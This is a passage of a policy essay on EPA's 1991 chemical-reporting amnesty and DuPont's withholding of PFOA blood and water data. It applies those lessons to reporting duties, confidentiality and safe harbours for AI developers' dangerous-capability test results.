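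The cap favoured the companies with the most to report. A company with 400 unreported animal studies paid $2,500 for each, while a company with ten paid the full $6,000 for each. But without the cap, the first company would have owed $2.4 million and might not have joined the amnesty, or might have reported only some of its studies.

### What DuPont knew about PFOA

DuPont joined the program in July 1991. For ten years it had held a finding about perfluorooctanoic acid (PFOA), a chemical it used to make Teflon products near Parkersburg, West Virginia.

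In 1981 DuPont detected PFOA in the blood of pregnant workers, and at least one of them had passed it to her fetus, according to EPA (2004). Los Angeles Times' *EPA Says DuPont Withheld Chemical's Danger* adds that two of five babies born to exposed employees had similar rare birth defects. Five births are too few to establish a cause. DuPont still moved female employees away from the chemical and told them to consult a doctor before becoming pregnant, but it did not tell EPA.

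DuPont also found PFOA in public water supplies near the plant in the mid-1980s. By 1991 it knew the level exceeded its own guideline of one part per billion for the community.

Reporting the 1981 blood results under the program would have cost DuPont at most $15,000, but the company did not submit them to EPA. DuPont later argued that it had already submitted similar data from laboratory animals and that the human results merely confirmed them. A company will use an amnesty to report only what it is willing to regard as a violation or thinks someone else might discover.

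In 1997 EPA asked DuPont directly, under the terms of a hazardous waste permit, for "known toxicological information" about PFOA. DuPont replied a month later and again left out the blood results. Bar-Gill and Porat argue that a direct question can work almost like a duty to disclose, but this depends on the company expecting someone to check its answer.

EPA learned of the blood results on 6 March 2001 from Robert Bilott, a lawyer who was suing DuPont on behalf of local residents. Bilott had obtained them through the lawsuit. After EPA brought its own case in 2004, DuPont gave the agency 41 boxes of records. EPA had already received most of these records, but it found three unreported studies from 1997 in which rats had inhaled related chemicals. DuPont claimed the names of those chemicals as confidential business information.

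The 1991 program complicated EPA's case on the drinking water. EPA had suspended part of its guidance on contamination while rewriting it, and in 1996 it promised DuPont not to seek penalties over contamination data that predated the new version, which did not appear until June 2003. DuPont argued that the promise therefore covered everything it had learned about the water before that date. EPA replied that it had never excused DuPont for the years from 1991 to 1996. The judge found the documents unclear, and EPA accepted that it might recover nothing on this count.

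### The fine and the stakes

DuPont settled in December 2005 without admitting guilt. EPA (2005) called the fine the largest civil administrative penalty it had ever obtained under an environmental law. The fine looks smaller when compared with the other sums involved. The figure for the residents' lawsuit comes from Inside Justice's *Record EPA Penalty Calls for Action, Not Celebration*.

| What the sum was for | Amount |
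|---|---|
| Reporting the 1981 blood results under the 1991 program | At most $15,000 |
| The 2005 fine, for eight alleged violations | $10.25 million |
| Environmental projects that DuPont agreed to fund | $6.25 million |
| Settlement of the residents' lawsuit | At least $107.6 million |
| The theoretical maximum fine for the 1981 results alone | $183.8 million |

EPA settled for less than 6% of the maximum because it doubted that it could win much more. DuPont had hidden the blood results for twenty years, but a judge might have counted only the five years before the complaint, which would have cut the maximum for those results to $16.6 million. If EPA also failed to prove that DuPont's silence had directly disrupted the agency's work, EPA's penalty policy would have divided the daily rate by 30.

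The fine would have looked even smaller to a company deciding in 1981 whether to report. About $3.2 million set aside that year at 5% interest would have grown to $10.25 million by 2005, and the company might never have had to pay. The campaign group EWG estimates that the delay earned DuPont several hundred million dollars in profit a year. Even at $200 million a year, the fine equals about 19 days' profit. That comparison assumes that a report in 1981 would have stopped the business, which nobody can know. EPA claimed only that earlier reporting might have sped up its assessment of PFOA.

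The public had more at stake than the company. The Los Angeles Times' *DuPont Settles Charges That It Hid Toxic Risk Data* reports that researchers had found PFOA in the blood of 95% of Americans tested. As the science developed, EPA lowered the level at which people near the plant had to receive alternative drinking water or water treatment, from 150 parts per billion in 2002 to 0.5 in 2006 and 0.07 in 2017, according to its *E.I. DuPont de Nemours and Company and The Chemours Company PFOA Settlements*.

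The case got other companies' attention. EPA wrote that after its first complaint in July 2004, it received significantly more reports under section 8(e) and more voluntary submissions about lesser risks. But DuPont later paid $3.3 million to settle a second case about unreported risks, according to the Center for Public Integrity.

### Did the duty discourage testing?

The economic models predict that companies will test less under a duty to disclose, but the evidence from the chemical industry is weak. GAO found in 1994 that industry performed only limited tests on new chemicals, and its 2005 report *Chemical Regulation* found that companies generally did not test them voluntarily. These findings fit the models, but tests cost money and the law allowed companies to sell untested chemicals, so they might have tested just as little without section 8(e). To separate the two explanations, a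 researcher would need similar companies that did not have to report, but the duty covered the whole industry from the start.

The companies' complaint that high fines deterred them from searching their files is more direct evidence, but it concerns old studies, and the companies wanted lower fines.

Other facts suggest that any effect was limited. DuPont went on sampling water and blood for years while it was subject to the duty. Auer and colleagues count more than 20,000 substantial-risk reports since 1977, including toxicity tests and reports of injured workers. Companies also have reasons to test that are unrelated to EPA, such as protecting their workers and meeting other countries' requirements. The European Union already required tests of new chemicals in the early 1990s.

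EPA's treatment of untested chemicals gave some companies another reason not to test. When a company submits no data on a new chemical, EPA estimates the danger from tests on molecules with a similar structure. This estimate is like the average of 50 that the regulator gave untested developers in the earlier example. A company that suspects its chemical is more dangerous than similar ones is better off accepting the estimate than running a test and having to report the result. A 1993 study compared EPA's estimates with European test results and found that the estimates were not always accurate.

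In 2016, Congress passed the Lautenberg Act, which made it easier for EPA to demand tests. The agency can now order a company to produce information it needs to review a new chemical or evaluate the risks of one already in use, without first writing a rule (EPA, 2020). EPA still has to choose the chemical and the test, so this falls short of a general duty to test. But a company that receives an order must produce the information even if it has been hiding a study, and must run the test if it has no information.

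### A similar duty for AI developers

If a law applied the wording of section 8(e) to AI, a developer whose model matched trained biologists on the virus test would have to report the result within 30 days, even if it had decided not to release the model. It could not wait for conclusive proof. The duty would cover tests by smaller developers, which California's SB 53 lets them keep private, and would go further than SB 53's rule on "any assessment" of risk from internal use. As with chemicals, developers that ran no tests would have nothing to report.

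Proposals for AI reporting have tried to make developers more willing to share bad news. In 2024, Kolt and colleagues proposed combining reporting with confidentiality and safe harbours, which are promises not to punish a company for information it reports under set conditions. The same year, O'Brien and colleagues proposed a government coordinator to receive reports of dual-use capabilities, which people can use for both good and harm. The coordinator would pass the reports to the people best placed to prepare defences.

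Later rules more often include confidentiality than protection from punishment. California keeps the summaries about internal use confidential, and the EU's AI Office does the same with business secrets in Model Reports. Neither gives developers a general amnesty for results they should have reported earlier.

Confidentiality claims can keep health officials and the public from seeing what companies report. GAO cites a 1992 study in which more than 90% of the new-chemical notices reviewed contained information claimed as confidential. EPA thought many of the claims were excessive but lacked the staff to challenge most of them, and state health officials could not see the data. In the 1991 program, EPA required companies to justify each claim when they made it and to supply a second copy for the public with the confidential information removed. An AI regulator could require the same, so the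 public would at least learn that a developer had reported a dangerous result.

### What protection costs

An amnesty encourages developers to disclose hidden test results by making it cheaper to confess than to stay silent. Suppose a developer has hidden a failed test, the fine for hiding it is $1 million, and the regulator discovers one in five hidden tests. Confessing would cost $1 million and silence would cost $200,000 on average, so the developer stays silent. If the regulator offers to settle for $6,000, the developer confesses. But if developers expect another amnesty, they can hide the next failed test and expect to pay only $6,000 for that too.

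A settlement of $150,000 would still be cheaper than silence and would preserve most of the deterrent. But the regulator would have to judge the odds of discovery well. If developers believed the chance was one in ten, they would expect silence to cost $100,000, and none would come forward.

EPA tried to protect the deterrent by calling the 1991 program a one-time offer and warning that it would pursue companies that stayed out. In April 1995 it announced an interim version of a standing policy for environmental violations in general. EPA would reduce civil penalties, and not recommend criminal prosecution, for companies that looked for violations, disclosed them and corrected them. Under a standing policy, companies are not tempted to wait for the next amnesty. Requiring correction also makes the protection harder to abuse. For an AI developer, correction could mean fixing the model's safeguards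 as well as handing over the missing result.

A safe harbour can also cover the danger that a test reveals, rather than the delay in reporting it. This would encourage testing, but perhaps not enough. In the earlier example, a developer under a duty to disclose averaged 45 points if it tested and 50 if it did not. If the regulator also fined every developer with a score below 50 by 20 points, a developer that tested would average only 35. A safe harbour would cancel the fine and bring the average back to 45, which is still less than the 50 it would average without testing. The regulator would still, rightly, think worse of a model with a bad score and might block its release.

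Protection of this kind also gives developers less reason to prevent dangerous capabilities during training, since they could escape punishment by reporting, for example, that a model helps people make viruses. A narrower promise would protect a developer from fines over the test result but leave it liable for any harm the model later causes.

The PFOA case is a strong reason to keep that liability. The residents' lawsuit cost DuPont more than ten times as much as EPA's fine, and EPA learned about the blood results from documents the lawsuit produced. A safe harbour that blocked private lawsuits against AI developers would remove both the larger penalty and a way to find out what a developer had hidden.
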